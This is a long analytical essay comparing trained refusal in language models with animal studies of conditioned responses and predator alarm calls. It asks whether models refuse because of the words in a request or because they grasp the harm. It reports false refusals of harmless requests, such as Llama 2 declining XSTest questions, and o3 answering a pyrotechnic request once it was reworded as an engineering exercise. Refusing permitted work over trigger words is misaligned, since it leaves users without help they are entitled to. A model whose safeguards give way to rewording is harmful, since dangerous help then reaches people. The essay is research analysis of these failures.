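# Whether a language model's trained safety words can guide its behaviour without grounded meaning

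## What it would mean for a warning word to work without its meaning

Developers train language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, to decline requests for dangerous help. A model trained this way should refuse to explain how to blow up a house but should explain how to blow up a balloon. The requests differ in the referent of "blow up", meaning the thing, event or property in the world that the phrase stands for. In the first request it stands for destruction with explosives, and in the second for filling something with air. Kim and Kim (2026) use this pair in *Refuse without Refusal* to illustrate false refusal, in which a model turns down a harmless request, often because it contains dangerous-sounding words.

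A model might learn to decline when "blow up" appears near "house" and to help when it appears near "balloon", without representing rubble or air. The words would then be cues, which a learner responds to whatever they stand for. A model with a richer grasp of the two requests would represent something about explosions and inflation, and about what each does to people nearby. The difference may not show while requests use familiar wording, but when the wording changes, a model that relies on cues may refuse a harmless request or help with a dangerous one.

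### How a model comes to refuse

A language model starts from text alone. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes how the model splits text into tokens (words, parts of words and punctuation marks), turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers), and estimates the probability of every possible next token. Training compares these estimates with the token that actually follows and adjusts the model's parameters to make that token more probable in that context. After hundreds of billions of words, tokens that occur in similar contexts have similar vectors.

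This procedure does not reward refusing as such. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports that base models, which have had only this first training, almost never refuse. The instruction-tuned versions refuse reliably, but they also refuse harmless requests more often.

Refusal comes mostly from a further stage called fine-tuning. Developers pair harmful requests with refusals, mix in ordinary requests with helpful answers, and train the model to reproduce the answers. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the quantity that training minimises as a weighted sum:

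L = α · (error on refusals to harmful requests) + (1 − α) · (error on helpful answers to harmless requests)

A larger α increases refusal but somewhat reduces helpfulness. Refusal training takes few examples. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), citing Bianchi and colleagues, reports that making refusal pairs about 5% of the training set is often enough to get safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts. Kim and Kim used 256 safety examples alongside 1,024 general ones.

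The formula does not mark which part of a harmful request earned the refusal. Xue and colleagues give the example of a user who wants help with a fake testimonial video, in which actors pose as genuine customers. The fraud is the reason to decline, but training ties the refusal just as much to "create a video" and "Can you help me". To test this, they had GPT-4o strip the harmful content from the training requests, and they put the harmless remainders to an "uncensored" variant of Llama 3 8B. It refused 4% of them before fine-tuning and 71% after fine-tuning with α = 0.2. When GPT-4o reworded the remainders so that they resembled the originals less, refusal fell to 45%. (With α = 1 the model refused every remainder, but that run contained no helpful answers at all, so it tells us little about particular wording.)

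Many developers add a stage that compares answers. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the report on an open model of that name, describes pairs of answers, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. The rejected answer is unsafe if the request is harmful, and a needless refusal if the request is harmless. This should weaken a simple link between an alarming word and refusal, at least where the harmless requests contain such words. OpenAI went further with GPT-5. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe a reward that multiplies a score for helpfulness by a score for safety, each between 0 and 1, so an unsafe answer gets no reward however helpful it is. The reward therefore depends more on what the model writes than on what the user seems to want.

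OpenAI still uses trained refusals, which it lists in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) as one layer of protection alongside separate classifiers. It reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its tests of attempts to get around the cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI can also set Astra to refuse more requests from users it flags as high-risk.

### Activations, directions and steering

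As a model processes a request, each layer computes a new vector of numbers, called activations, for each token. We can picture an activation vector as a point in a space with many dimensions, and a direction as a line in that space along which some property varies.

Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, built such a direction from single words. They appended either a harm word or a neutral word of matched length to the same prompt ("bomb" or "garden", "illegal" or "compass"), recorded the activations just before the model began its answer, and took the difference between the two. They averaged these differences over 96 prompts and 24 word pairs to isolate what the harm words had in common. If *d* is the resulting direction and *h* is the activation vector for a new request, the projection of *h* on *d* measures how far the request has moved the model's activations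 along that direction.

Steering replaces *h* with *h* + *a*·*d*, and the model's computation continues from the new value. A positive *a* moves *h* along the direction *d*, and a negative *a* moves it the opposite way. Zhang and colleagues tried this on eight open models: five sizes of Qwen3.5 from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-4-E2B and Phi-4-mini. Adding the direction to unaltered prompts raised the refusal rate by 4 to 39 percentage points, depending on the model, while random directions of equal size raised it by at most 2 points.

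So the direction is a cause of refusal in these models, but it is less clear what it represents. The appended words had no role in the requests, and the experiment would give the same result whether the direction tracks danger or only the occurrence of an alarming word.

### Three claims

A model that refuses when it sees a warning word does not necessarily know what the word means. Inferring that it does can conflate at least three claims: that the model responds reliably to the word, that it represents what the word refers to, and that this representation produces the response. The first claim could be true without the other two, or the first two could be true while the word itself, rather than the representation, triggers the response.

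Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, review how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists talk about representation. They give good grounds for distinguishing internal states that carry information, states that hold useful information in a usable form, and states that the system actually uses. No cognitive system need be involved for something to carry information. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) gives the standard example of tree rings, which carry information about a tree's age. Similarly, a word in a request can carry information about harm just because it appears more often in harmful requests.

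To represent what a warning word refers to, and not just the word, the model would need a state that is present when a request concerns demolishing a house, whether the user writes "blow up", "level" or "bring down", and absent when the request concerns blowing up balloons. Experiments can test this fairly modest requirement. Referential grounding is a stricter requirement, under which a representation must be connected to its referent without depending on an outside interpreter. Whether text alone can supply that connection is a question for theories of reference.

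Even an internal state that tracks a word's referent perfectly may have no effect on the model's behaviour. Researchers often train a small classifier, called a probe, to read some property off a model's activations. Baker and colleagues point out that successful decoding shows only that the information is there in an accessible form. Showing that the model uses it generally requires intervening on the activations. Their example from neuroscience is the fusiform face area, a brain region whose activity carries information about faces. The evidence that people use this information is that electrical stimulation of the area produces face-like percepts and damage to it impairs face recognition.

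Developers should probably worry most about a model that represents the danger but refuses because of the word. Such a model would answer questions about explosives correctly, which would reassure anyone who examined its knowledge, but its refusals would still depend on how the request was worded.

### A cue that works without a referent

An example with invented numbers shows how well a response could do without any representation of what a word refers to. Suppose a model receives 1,000 requests, 100 of them harmful. A certain word occurs in 90 of the harmful requests and 45 of the 900 harmless ones. A one-line program that refuses whenever the word occurs would refuse 90% of the harmful requests and 5% of the harmless ones.

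| Invented setting | Harmful requests with the word (of 100) | Harmless requests with the word (of 900) | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Refusals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 | 45 | 90% | 5% | 67% |
| Word common in harmless requests | 90 | 450 | 90% | 50% | 17% |
| Harmful requests also drop the word | 10 | 450 | 10% | 50% | 2% |

In the original setting, the program refuses 90% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones. Of its 135 refusals, 90 (67%) are correct. This makes it a reasonable safety filter, even though it contains no information about what the word means. It works because the word is 18 times as frequent in harmful requests as in harmless ones (90% against 5%). The odds that a request is harmful are 1 to 9 before checking for the word, and finding it multiplies them by 18, to 2 to 1.

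Suppose the same program runs at a company that makes video games, where people use the word innocently all day, and 450 harmless requests contain it. The program still catches 90% of the harmful requests, but it also refuses half of the harmless ones, and only 90 of its 540 refusals (17%) are right. The rule and the word's meaning are the same as before, but the word is now only 1.8 times as frequent in harmful requests as in harmless ones, so it is much weaker evidence of harm.

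If people with harmful aims then learn to avoid the word, so that only 10 of their 100 requests contain it, the program misses 90% of the harmful requests. Worse, only about 2% of requests with the word are now harmful, compared with about 17% of those without it, so the program refuses the safer group.

Real test collections can resemble the original setting. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained a naive Bayes classifier, which does little more than count words and short word sequences, to separate published sets of harmful requests from published sets of harmless ones. Its accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and was above 95% for most pairs of sets. A model could therefore score highly on such collections by responding only to the wording, so a high score supports only the claim about response.

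### Five tests

To go beyond that claim, an experimenter has to separate the word from its referent or examine the model's internals. Each of the five ways to do this has a weakness that the others partly make up for.

An obvious first test is to change the wording of a request but keep what it refers to the same. If a model declines to explain how to blow up a house, it should also decline when the user asks how to bring one down with a home-made charge. Yuan and colleagues show o3, an OpenAI model with refusal training, failing in this way. Two prompts asked for the same technical values for setting off a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance. o3 fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused the one that began by asking how to light the charge. This is a single pair, chosen to make a point. Wording can also be evidence about the person asking, so a careful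 test would keep the apparent intent the same too.

The reverse test keeps the word and changes the referent, as in a request to blow up a balloon. Baker and colleagues discuss a similar case in animals: studies that purport to show frogs hunting cardboard cutouts just as they hunt worms, if the cutouts have the same general shape and movement. This suggests that the frog detects prey using only the features that cutouts and worms share, although an unnatural stimulus might also trigger a different mechanism. Similarly, if a model refuses the balloon request, this suggests that it responds only to the phrase "blow up", which harmful and harmless requests share. A pass is harder to interpret, because the model may have learned "balloon" as a second cue that cancels the first. To test for this, the experimenter needs many word combinations that were not in the training data.

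A test can also keep the wording of the request and change the consequences. The user might add that the house is a cardboard model on a film set, or that the balloon, once inflated, will seal the only air vent of an occupied room. If the model's response depends on the expected harm, it should change in both cases without retraining. Psychologists use a similar procedure with animals, called outcome devaluation, in which they change the value of an outcome and check whether the response to the cue for that outcome changes. The results are harder to interpret with language models because users sometimes lie. A model that still refuses after being told about the film set may represent the new consequence well enough but follow a policy of not believing such claims. The balloon version avoids this problem because a person with bad intentions has little reason to invent a danger.

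The test closest to the last row of the table uses new dangers described without trained words. The experimenter writes requests whose harm follows from facts about the world and that contain none of the vocabulary of the refusal examples. If the model complies, either it does not know that the act is dangerous or its refusals do not draw on that knowledge. Asking the model in a separate conversation whether the act is dangerous helps to distinguish these explanations. A larger obstacle is that the experimenter must know what the refusal examples contained, which is feasible for models that researchers fine-tune themselves but mostly not for commercial ones.

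Finally, one can examine the model's internal state, but the results of Wang and colleagues give reason for caution. They trained probes on the activations of Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The probes were at least 98% accurate on held-out requests from the collections used in training. On new collections of harmful requests, accuracy fell sharply, in one case (Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct) from 99.4% to below 1%. The team then replaced the harmful content with something innocent but kept the sentence form, changing a request about making a bomb, for example, to one about making bread. The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these requests as harmless. After GPT-4o reworded a subset of them to remove the instruction-like form, accuracy on that subset rose to between 83% and 100%.

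Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned patterns of instruction and trigger words. That seems right about the probes, but the models may still have had a better representation of harm, because a probe learns whatever most easily separates the two sets it was trained on. To look for a state that tracks the harm itself, one has to train the probe on requests where the trigger words appear without the harm they usually signal, or the harm appears without the words.

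One must also change the model's internal state and observe its response. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) includes this test in its definition of representation. An activation pattern represents a property only if copying the pattern into another input can make the model wrongly treat that input as having the property. Copying activations from the house request into the balloon request should therefore lead the model to treat inflation as demolition, not merely to refuse. *Representation in large language models* (2025) disputes that misrepresentation belongs among the criteria, but also requires a representation to play a role in behaviour. *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022) combined several such tests on an earlier generation of networks, which met a number of the criteria for having a concept but failed those related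 to causality.

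## How animal experiments tell a trained response from knowledge of the danger

Psychologists have long faced this problem with animals, which cannot say what they know. A rat that freezes when it hears a tone may expect an electric shock, or the tone may set off freezing without any expectation, and the behaviour looks the same either way. To tell the two apart, experimenters need situations where an animal that expects something specific would behave differently from one that merely responds. Laboratory researchers created such situations by changing the value of food. Field biologists who study alarm calls cannot easily change how dangerous a leopard is, so they have mostly changed what the listeners already know about the predators nearby.

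### Two accounts of a conditioned response

A conditioned response is one that a cue produces because the cue was paired with some outcome in the past. For example, a dog salivates at a sound that used to come before food. A rat presses a lever that used to deliver pellets, and the cue is the sight of the lever and the chamber around it.

For much of the twentieth century, many psychologists held that this kind of learning links the cue directly to the action. Each reward strengthens the link, but the animal does not store what the reward was. On the rival account, the animal learns that pressing the lever leads to a particular food, and it presses because it wants that food. In their simplest form, the two accounts look like this:

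Cue to action: tendency to press = *H*

Cue to outcome: tendency to press = *P* × *U*

*H* is the strength of a habit, which grows a little with each rewarded press. *P* is the amount of food the rat expects from a press, and *U* is what that food is worth to the rat now.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one rat has *H* = 5 and another has *P* = 0.5 and *U* = 10. Both have a tendency of 5, so they press equally often. Now the food loses all its value, so *U* falls to 0. The second rat's tendency drops to 0 before it touches the lever again. The first rat's tendency stays at 5 because *H* does not depend on the food's value, and it falls only after further presses bring no reward.

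### Spoiling the food

Adams and Dickinson tested this difference with hungry rats in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981). In the first stage, the rats learned to press a lever for one food and received a second food whether or not they pressed.

The second stage took place without the lever. One group ate the same food they had earned by pressing, then received an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. After several pairings, these rats ate much less of the food. Rats in the comparison group also became ill, but not after eating that food, so it kept its value for them.

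In the final stage, the rats could press the lever again, but it delivered nothing. The rats that had learned to avoid the food it used to deliver pressed it less than the comparison rats.

The test had to be run without food, because otherwise the first group could have learned during it that pressing the lever now led to something unpleasant. Their lower rate of pressing would then not have shown what they knew beforehand. Since no food arrived, they had never experienced the lever and the spoiled food together, so they must have combined two things they learned separately, that pressing gives this food and that this food makes them ill. General sickness does not explain the difference, because both groups had been ill.

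Other experimenters train each rat on two levers, one for pellets and one for a sugar solution, and then let it eat its fill of one of the foods. Normal rats then press less on the lever that used to deliver that food. This version is in some ways more convincing, since a rat that had merely lost its appetite would press less on both levers.

Longer training can make the response less sensitive to its consequences. In a follow-up, Adams (1982) gave some rats 100 rewarded presses and others 500 before spoiling the food. The rats with 100 pressed less afterwards, as in the earlier study. Those with 500 went on pressing about as much as rats whose food was still good. The 500-press rats had learned to avoid the spoiled food just as well as the 100-press rats, so in one sense they knew that it was bad, but this knowledge did not affect their pressing.

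The amount of training alone does not show whether an animal's response has become a habit. Kosaki and Dickinson (2010) found that rats trained at length on two actions with two different foods still adjusted their actions when a food lost its value, while rats trained on a single action did not. A plausible reason is that having to choose keeps the difference between the foods relevant.

### Alarm calls and the predators they announce

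Many animals call when they detect a predator, and other animals that hear these calls take cover. Biologists describe a call as functionally referential if callers give it in response to one kind of thing and the call alone makes listeners respond in a way that suits that thing. This definition covers only behaviour and leaves open what goes on inside the caller or the listener.

The classic experiment studied vervet monkeys in East Africa, which have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. Seyfarth, Cheney and Marler (1980) hid a loudspeaker near wild vervets and played recordings of the calls when no predator was present. The monkeys ran into trees after leopard alarms, looked up or ran into bushes after eagle alarms, and stood on their hind legs and searched the ground after snake alarms. They responded even though the recordings sounded like a monkey in a tin can, according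 to a colleague's remark that the primatologist Julia Fischer reported forty years later.

These playbacks show that the call alone is enough to produce the right escape, even when the vervet sees neither a predator nor the caller running away. They do not show that a vervet thinks of a leopard when it hears a leopard alarm, because a vervet with only three separate links, from three sounds to three kinds of escape, would also pass the test. Zuberbühler (2005) points out in *Linguistic prerequisites in the primate lineage* that honeybees would meet the same standard. Bees fly to food after a returning bee signals its location with a dance, although the mechanism may have little in common with understanding a word.

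Cheney and Seyfarth later made some progress by playing one vervet's leopard alarm repeatedly, with no leopard around, until the listener stopped responding. When they played the same vervet's eagle alarm, the listener responded strongly, so it had not simply learned to ignore an unreliable caller. However, the loss of interest did carry over between two calls that vervets give when they meet a neighbouring group, even though the calls sound different. The monkeys seemed to sort calls by what they were about, or at least by the situation in which they occurred.

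### The same predator in a different sound

Zuberbühler, Cheney and Seyfarth (1999), in *Conceptual semantics in a nonhuman primate*, extended this idea in a study of Diana monkeys, which live in West African forests. Leopards and crowned eagles hunt them, and the males have a different alarm call for each predator. Females answer with their own alarm calls, which sound different from the males' but are just as specific to the predator.

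The researchers played two sounds to a wild group of monkeys from the same hidden spot, five minutes apart, and counted the females' alarm calls. In one condition the group heard eagle shrieks twice. The females called a lot the first time and little the second, presumably because they already knew about the eagle. In the crucial condition the group heard a male's eagle alarm and then eagle shrieks, which sound little alike but both indicate an eagle. In the control condition the group heard a male's leopard alarm and then eagle shrieks.

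In the last two conditions, the monkeys called little when the shrieks followed the eagle alarm and a lot when they followed the leopard alarm. If the monkeys attended only to sound, they should have called a lot in both conditions, because the shrieks would have been new to them each time. The pattern was the same with leopard growls, which drew few calls after the leopard alarm and many after the eagle alarm.

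Zuberbühler repeated the test with the alarm calls of Campbell's monkeys, a neighbouring species whose males have their own leopard and eagle alarms. His report, *Interspecies semantic communication in two forest primates* (2000), gives the number of groups in each condition:

| First sound | Second sound, five minutes later | Diana monkey groups | Response to the second sound |
|---|---|---|---|
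| Campbell's eagle alarms | Eagle shrieks | 12 | Few eagle alarms |
| Campbell's leopard alarms | Eagle shrieks | 7 | Many eagle alarms |
| Campbell's leopard alarms | Leopard growls | 11 | Few leopard alarms |
| Campbell's eagle alarms | Leopard growls | 12 | Many leopard alarms |

Both differences were statistically significant, though not by a wide margin (*p* < 0.05 for eagle shrieks and *p* < 0.03 for leopard growls, in one-sided tests). The test statistics imply that groups that had heard the matching alarm gave more calls than groups that had heard the other alarm in about 25% of possible pairings for eagle shrieks and about 20% for leopard growls, counting ties as half. With no effect, the figure would be 50%.

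Zuberbühler concludes that alarm calls and predator sounds evoke the same mental representation of the predator. This is a natural reading, but I think the experiment's design also allows a simpler one.

The monkeys had usually given their own eagle alarms in response to the first sound. If male eagle alarms and eagle shrieks both trigger the same response, and monkeys call less for a while after giving it, they would call little at eagle shrieks that followed an eagle alarm. They would call a lot at shrieks that followed a leopard alarm, because they had not just given the eagle response. The results show that the two sounds lead to something shared, but this could be the listener's own alarm response rather than a representation of an eagle.

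### One call with two possible causes

Another of Zuberbühler's experiments is harder to explain in this way. Crested guinea fowl, which live on the forest floor, give loud alarm calls to leopards. They usually flee from humans in silence, but give the same calls when a human chases them. The cause of the calls matters to a Diana monkey, whose best response is to call loudly at a leopard but hide quietly from a poacher with a gun. Leopards depend on surprise and tend to leave once their prey has noticed them.

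In *Causal cognition in a non-human primate* (2000), Zuberbühler first played the guinea fowl alarms with no other information. The 13 monkey groups that heard them responded much as 12 other groups did to leopard growls. Ten groups heard the alarm of the helmeted guinea fowl, a savannah bird that does not live in the forest. This alarm sounds similar, but the monkeys gave far fewer leopard alarms in response. They had apparently learned what the local bird's call usually means.

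He then led the monkeys to expect either a human or a leopard. Fifteen groups heard human speech and, five minutes later, guinea fowl alarms from the same place. These groups called at a much lower rate than 12 groups that had heard leopard growls first (*p* < 0.009), and only one of the 15 gave any leopard alarms. Only three of the groups that had heard growls gave leopard alarms, but the 12 groups kept up other loud alert calls, as monkeys do when they already know about a leopard.

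Human speech does not make Diana monkeys give leopard alarms, so the first 15 groups were not silent because they had already used up that response. Fear of the voices does not explain their silence either, because 14 groups that heard human speech followed by leopard growls responded to the growls with leopard alarms. The guinea fowl call had lost its usual effect only because a human could have caused it.

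This is about as close as the field experiments come to outcome devaluation. The cue stays the same, the monkeys receive no new training with it, and their response changes with what they have just learned about its likely cause. Still, some groups may have met humans and calling guinea fowls together before, and could have learned to stay quiet when both were present. Zuberbühler admits that one can nearly always construct a chain of associations that would explain the behaviour, especially for wild animals whose past nobody knows. He also compared groups that were used to researchers with groups that were not, and found no significant difference, but only five groups were used to researchers, so the comparison could have missed a fairly large difference.

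Experience clearly affects what Diana monkeys can infer from a call. In a separate study of chimpanzee alarm calls, Zuberbühler (2000) found that some Diana monkey groups treated the calls as a sign of a leopard, while others went quiet, as they do when chimpanzees themselves are hunting. The quiet groups also failed to anticipate the leopard when its growls followed.

### What a listener expects to find

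Suzuki reasoned that if a call makes the listener think of a particular predator, the listener should become better at noticing things that look like it. Japanese tits, small songbirds related to chickadees, give a special "jar" call when they see a snake and a more general "chicka" call for other predators such as crows and martens.

For *Alarm calls evoke a visual search image of a predator in birds*, Suzuki (2018) attracted a wild tit by playing jar calls, then moved a short wooden stick up a tree trunk or along the ground the way a snake moves. Suzuki later explained that the stick had to look somewhat like a snake but not produce a response on its own. Tits that had heard jar calls approached and inspected the stick. According to *National Geographic*, tits mostly ignored it if they had heard general alarm calls, or if they had heard jar calls but saw the stick swing from side to side.

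The swinging stick is the most useful part of the design. If the jar call merely triggered approach, the tits should have gone to any nearby object, and if it merely put them on edge, they should have inspected anything that moved. Neither account explains why the type of movement mattered. The tits seem to have expected something with roughly the shape and movement of a snake, which is good evidence that they linked the call to an object. However, they may not have expected much more than this. A stick moved like a snake fooled them, and the test does not show whether they expected a danger to their eggs or just a long object on a tree.

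How tits respond to a jar call also depends on where they are. *Assessment of predation risk through referential communication in incubating birds* reports that females sitting on eggs left the nestbox immediately when they heard jar calls, and then all gazed at the ground. When they heard chicka calls, most stayed inside and looked out of the entrance. Both responses make sense, because jar calls warn of snakes, which can enter the box and eat the adult as well as the eggs, while chicka calls warn of crows and martens, which have to attack from outside. A single fixed response to jar calls could not explain why tits leave the nest in one situation and approach a stick in another, although a separate link between call and action for each situation could.

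The effect also occurs across species. Kyoto University's *How do birds understand 'foreign' calls?* (2020) describes Suzuki's follow-up, in which coal tits searched for a snake-like object after hearing another species' snake calls. The coal tits may have learned what these calls mean, but learning may not always be necessary. *Unlearned adaptive responses to heterospecific referential alarm calls in two bird species* (2023) studied varied tits and oriental tits in the forests of Seoul, where snakes are the main nest predators. According to its title, the birds responded suitably to another species' alarm calls without having learned to do so. An inherited response like this could protect a bird before it knows anything about snakes.

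### A bonobo chooses between symbols

In the experiments so far, researchers inferred what an animal expected from how it responded to danger. In *Conspecific alarm calls, but not food-associated calls...*, Lahiff, Clay and colleagues (2025) could ask more directly because they worked with Kanzi, a bonobo who had used lexigrams, visual symbols that stand for words, for about four decades. They wanted to know whether an alarm call made him think of the caller's fear, a threatening object, or both.

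In each trial Kanzi heard a recording of a bonobo call and then chose one of three lexigrams on a touchscreen, so guessing would be right a third of the time. One lexigram was the target and the other two were unrelated, such as "balloon" and "chase". The researchers used 48 alarm calls and 48 calls that bonobos give around food. Kanzi heard each call twice, once with a target for the emotion and once with a target for the object, which made 192 trials. He received no reward or feedback on these trials, so he could not learn the answers from them.

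| Type of call | Target symbol | Correct choices | Compared with chance (16 of 48) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | "Scare" | 46 of 48 (96%) | Above |
| Alarm | "Snake" | 29 of 48 (60%) | Above |
| Food | "Surprise" | 7 of 48 (15%) | Below |
| Food | "Food" | 13 of 48 (27%) | No significant difference |

Kanzi was also faster with "scare" (a median of 1.5 seconds) than with "snake" (2.3 seconds). Whether he knew the caller made no difference to his choices after alarm calls. The researchers then tried sequences of three food calls, and photographs of food in place of the symbol, but he still did no better than chance. They suggest that bonobos may need other information to interpret these calls, some of which also occur in other contexts.

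Lahiff and colleagues conclude that alarm calls gave Kanzi a representation of the caller's emotion and of an external object. The evidence for the emotion is strong, but the evidence for the object is weaker than the score suggests, because the researchers chose alternatives that did not frighten Kanzi. When "snake" appeared next to "balloon" and "key", it was the only frightening thing on the screen. Kanzi could have picked "snake" as the best match even if the call brought only fear to mind.

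Most of the alarm calls probably had nothing to do with snakes. Only one of the 48 was definitely a response to a snake, and another 17, recorded in the wild, may have been. The rest were responses to things like fireworks and thunder. Even if Kanzi chose "snake" for all 18 possible snake calls, at least 11 of his 29 correct choices followed calls about something else. The researchers reasonably treat "snake" as an example of a threat, but then the result is little evidence of whether he knew which threat the caller had met. A harder test would offer "snake" alongside symbols for other things that scare him, and use calls whose causes the researchers had seen.

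Some independent evidence comes from an eye-tracking study by Sato and co-workers (2022), described by Lahiff and colleagues, in which chimpanzees looked more at videos of snakes while they heard alarm calls. Screams, which callers also give when highly aroused, did not have this effect, so arousal alone probably doesn't explain it. But the snake was already on the screen when the call played, and a call may direct attention to a visible snake without bringing one to mind when there is none. The study also repeated the same combinations of sounds and videos, which makes its statistics less reliable.

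### A warning with no earlier meaning

Animals have a long history with most alarm calls, both as species and as individuals, so researchers can study how an animal learns a new warning by using a sound that has never meant anything to it. Magrath, Haff and colleagues (2015), in *Wild birds learn to eavesdrop on heterospecific alarm calls*, did this with superb fairy-wrens, small Australian birds that dive for cover when they hear a hawk alarm. The researchers played unfamiliar sounds while gliding a model predatory bird overhead. The fairy-wrens ignored the sounds at first, but after two days of training most fled when they heard the sounds alone. They did not flee from other unfamiliar sounds in the same way, so they had not just become more nervous.

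Potvin, Ratnayake and colleagues (2018), in *Birds learn socially to recognize heterospecific alarm calls by acoustic association*, then trained birds without showing them a hawk or a model of one. They played a new sound together with a chorus of familiar hawk alarms from fairy-wrens and other species. The birds learned to respond to the new sound, usually by fleeing, and still did so in tests over the following week.

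The fairy-wrens learned to treat a new sound as a warning entirely from hearing it with hawk alarm calls. This was useful, because a sound that regularly accompanies those calls is probably a sign of a hawk. But it is unclear whether the new sound makes the birds expect a hawk, makes them expect more alarm calls, or just frightens them into cover. Fleeing fits all three possibilities, so it doesn't show which one is correct.

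Work with rats suggests the difference could be important. Holland and Rescorla (1975) taught rats that one cue came before food, then taught them a second cue by pairing it with the first, without food. When the researchers made the food less valuable, the rats responded less to the first cue but largely kept responding to the second. They seem to have linked the second cue to a response or a state of excitement more than to the food. If fairy-wrens learn in a similar way, they might keep responding to a warning they learned from other warnings even after hawks had stopped being dangerous. This is speculative, because the experiment tested rats waiting for food rather than birds escaping from hawks, but a version of Suzuki's stick test with hawk-like shapes could help settle it.

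### Do the calls refer to anything?

Rendall, Owren and Ryan (2009) argue in *What do animal signals mean?* that researchers borrowed the ideas of meaning and information from human language and wrongly applied them to animal calls. In their view, callers use sound to influence listeners, and a harsh, abrupt noise makes a listener move by acting on its attention, arousal and emotions. The magazine *SAPIENS* compares this to people cringing at the sound of nails on a chalkboard, which they can do without thinking of anything in particular.

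The sound of a call can by itself trigger some responses. Zuberbühler mentions captive ring-tailed lemurs that had never heard the bird-of-prey alarm of sifakas, another kind of lemur, but looked up when researchers played it, probably because it shares acoustic features with their own alarm. In *Anti-Babel*, Schlenker, Coye and colleagues discuss the possibility that many animals share simple rules about sound, for example that faster calling means greater urgency and noisier calls mean something worse.

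A fixed effect of the sound does not fit the Diana monkeys' responses, however. They responded in the same way to the alarms of two species that sound very different. Their responses to the alarms of two kinds of guinea fowl differed, even though those alarms sound similar. The degree of threat does not seem to explain their own calls either. Zuberbühler played predator sounds to them from about 25 or 75 metres away, and from near the ground or high in the trees. In every case, the monkeys' choice of alarm call depended on the type of predator, though each condition included only five to seven groups.

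Male Campbell's monkeys sometimes give two low "boom" calls about half a minute before a series of alarm calls, typically when a tree falls or a predator is far away. Zuberbühler played Diana monkeys recordings of Campbell's leopard and eagle alarms, some with two booms added 25 seconds before the alarms. The Diana monkeys gave significantly fewer alarm calls when the recordings included booms, in tests with seven to nine groups per condition. Booms alone had no noticeable effect. An alarm that acted directly on the nervous system should have had much the same effect with or without booms. The booms may only be a second cue that cancels the first, but even then the response depends on more than the sound of the alarm.

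Rendall, Owren and Ryan could give a better reply, that listeners learn to associate emotions with sounds. This allows different sounds to have the same effect, and it explains why Kanzi was so good with "scare". To explain the other results, it would need one kind of fear for leopards, another for eagles, and a fear of snakes that makes a tit inspect a stick only if it moves like a snake. The emotion would then carry most of the information that a representation of the predator is supposed to carry, and the two sides would disagree more about what to call the listener's knowledge than about what the listener knows.

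Wheeler and Fischer (2012) make a different criticism in *Functionally referential signals*. They think the concept of functional reference has outlived its usefulness, because it suggests a similarity to words that the evidence does not support and draws attention away from how much listeners rely on context. Some calls also fail to meet the definition because callers do not reserve them for one kind of predator. In *A forest monkey's alarm call series to predator models*, Arnold, Pohlner and Zuberbühler recall an earlier study in which putty-nosed monkeys gave two distinct alarm calls, but gave both to eagles and to leopards. They suggest that the artificial predators in such tests may partly explain this.

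The guinea fowl and boom experiments seem to support Wheeler and Fischer. A functionally referential call is supposed to be enough by itself to produce the response, and in both experiments the monkeys' response depended on what they had heard before. But these experiments also give the best reason to credit the monkeys with knowledge of the danger. A listener that always responded the same way to a call would fit the definition of functional reference better, but would probably understand less.

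The caller may have no such understanding. Arnold and Bar-On (2020) separate what a call means to its producer from what it means to its receiver, and note that the role of concepts in producing calls is largely unknown. Lahiff and colleagues cite evidence that chimpanzees give some alarm calls voluntarily to change what others do, but nobody has tested this in most species. CARTA's *Meaning (Semantics/Pragmatics)*, a reference page on human origins, therefore cautiously describes a primate alarm call as a response to a type of danger, not necessarily a reference to a predator.

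None of the playback experiments can show whether the call itself refers to anything, because they measure only what listeners do. Schlenker and colleagues suggest that a Diana monkey may treat a Campbell's monkey's call as people treat smoke, as a sign of something going on nearby. Smoke does not refer to fire the way the word "fire" does, but a person who smells it can still expect flames, look for them, and stay calm if they remember that the neighbours are having a barbecue.

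## How single words change whether a model refuses

If a language model responds to more than an alarming word, it should still answer when the rest of the request makes that word harmless. Researchers have tested this by collecting harmless questions that sound dangerous and by changing one word of a request at a time.

### Harmless questions in dangerous-sounding words

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) was the first test devoted to false refusal. It has 250 harmless questions of ten types. Some use a word with two senses ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), some use a figure of speech, some have a violent verb with a harmless object, such as gutting a fish, and some set the violence in a video game. The researchers slightly edited these to make 200 dangerous questions, so that "kill a Python process", which means stopping a computer program, became "kill a person". A model that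 never refuses would score perfectly on the first set but fail the second.

The researchers tried the questions on three models and read all the answers themselves. Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters, fully refused 38% of the harmless questions and partly refused another 22%. Without its system prompt, Meta's standing instructions for the model, it fully refused 14%. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4%. Mistral 7B refused less than 1%, but it also complied with the most dangerous requests.

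Röttger and colleagues attribute false refusal to "lexical overfitting", meaning that models are too sensitive to certain words. This fits much of Llama 2's behaviour, but some of its answers show that it had processed the harmless context and refused anyway. Asked how to kill someone in the game Call of Duty, it declined to explain how to kill anyone, "whether in a video game or in real life". Asked about good ways of killing time at the airport, it refused to suggest anything harmful and then suggested some ways to pass the time.

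Alarming words explain GPT-4's refusals less well. Of its 16 full refusals, 13 concerned private details of fictional characters, such as James Bond's social security number, and nothing in that question sounds violent. GPT-4 seems to have responded to the kind of information requested, even though the character is fictional.

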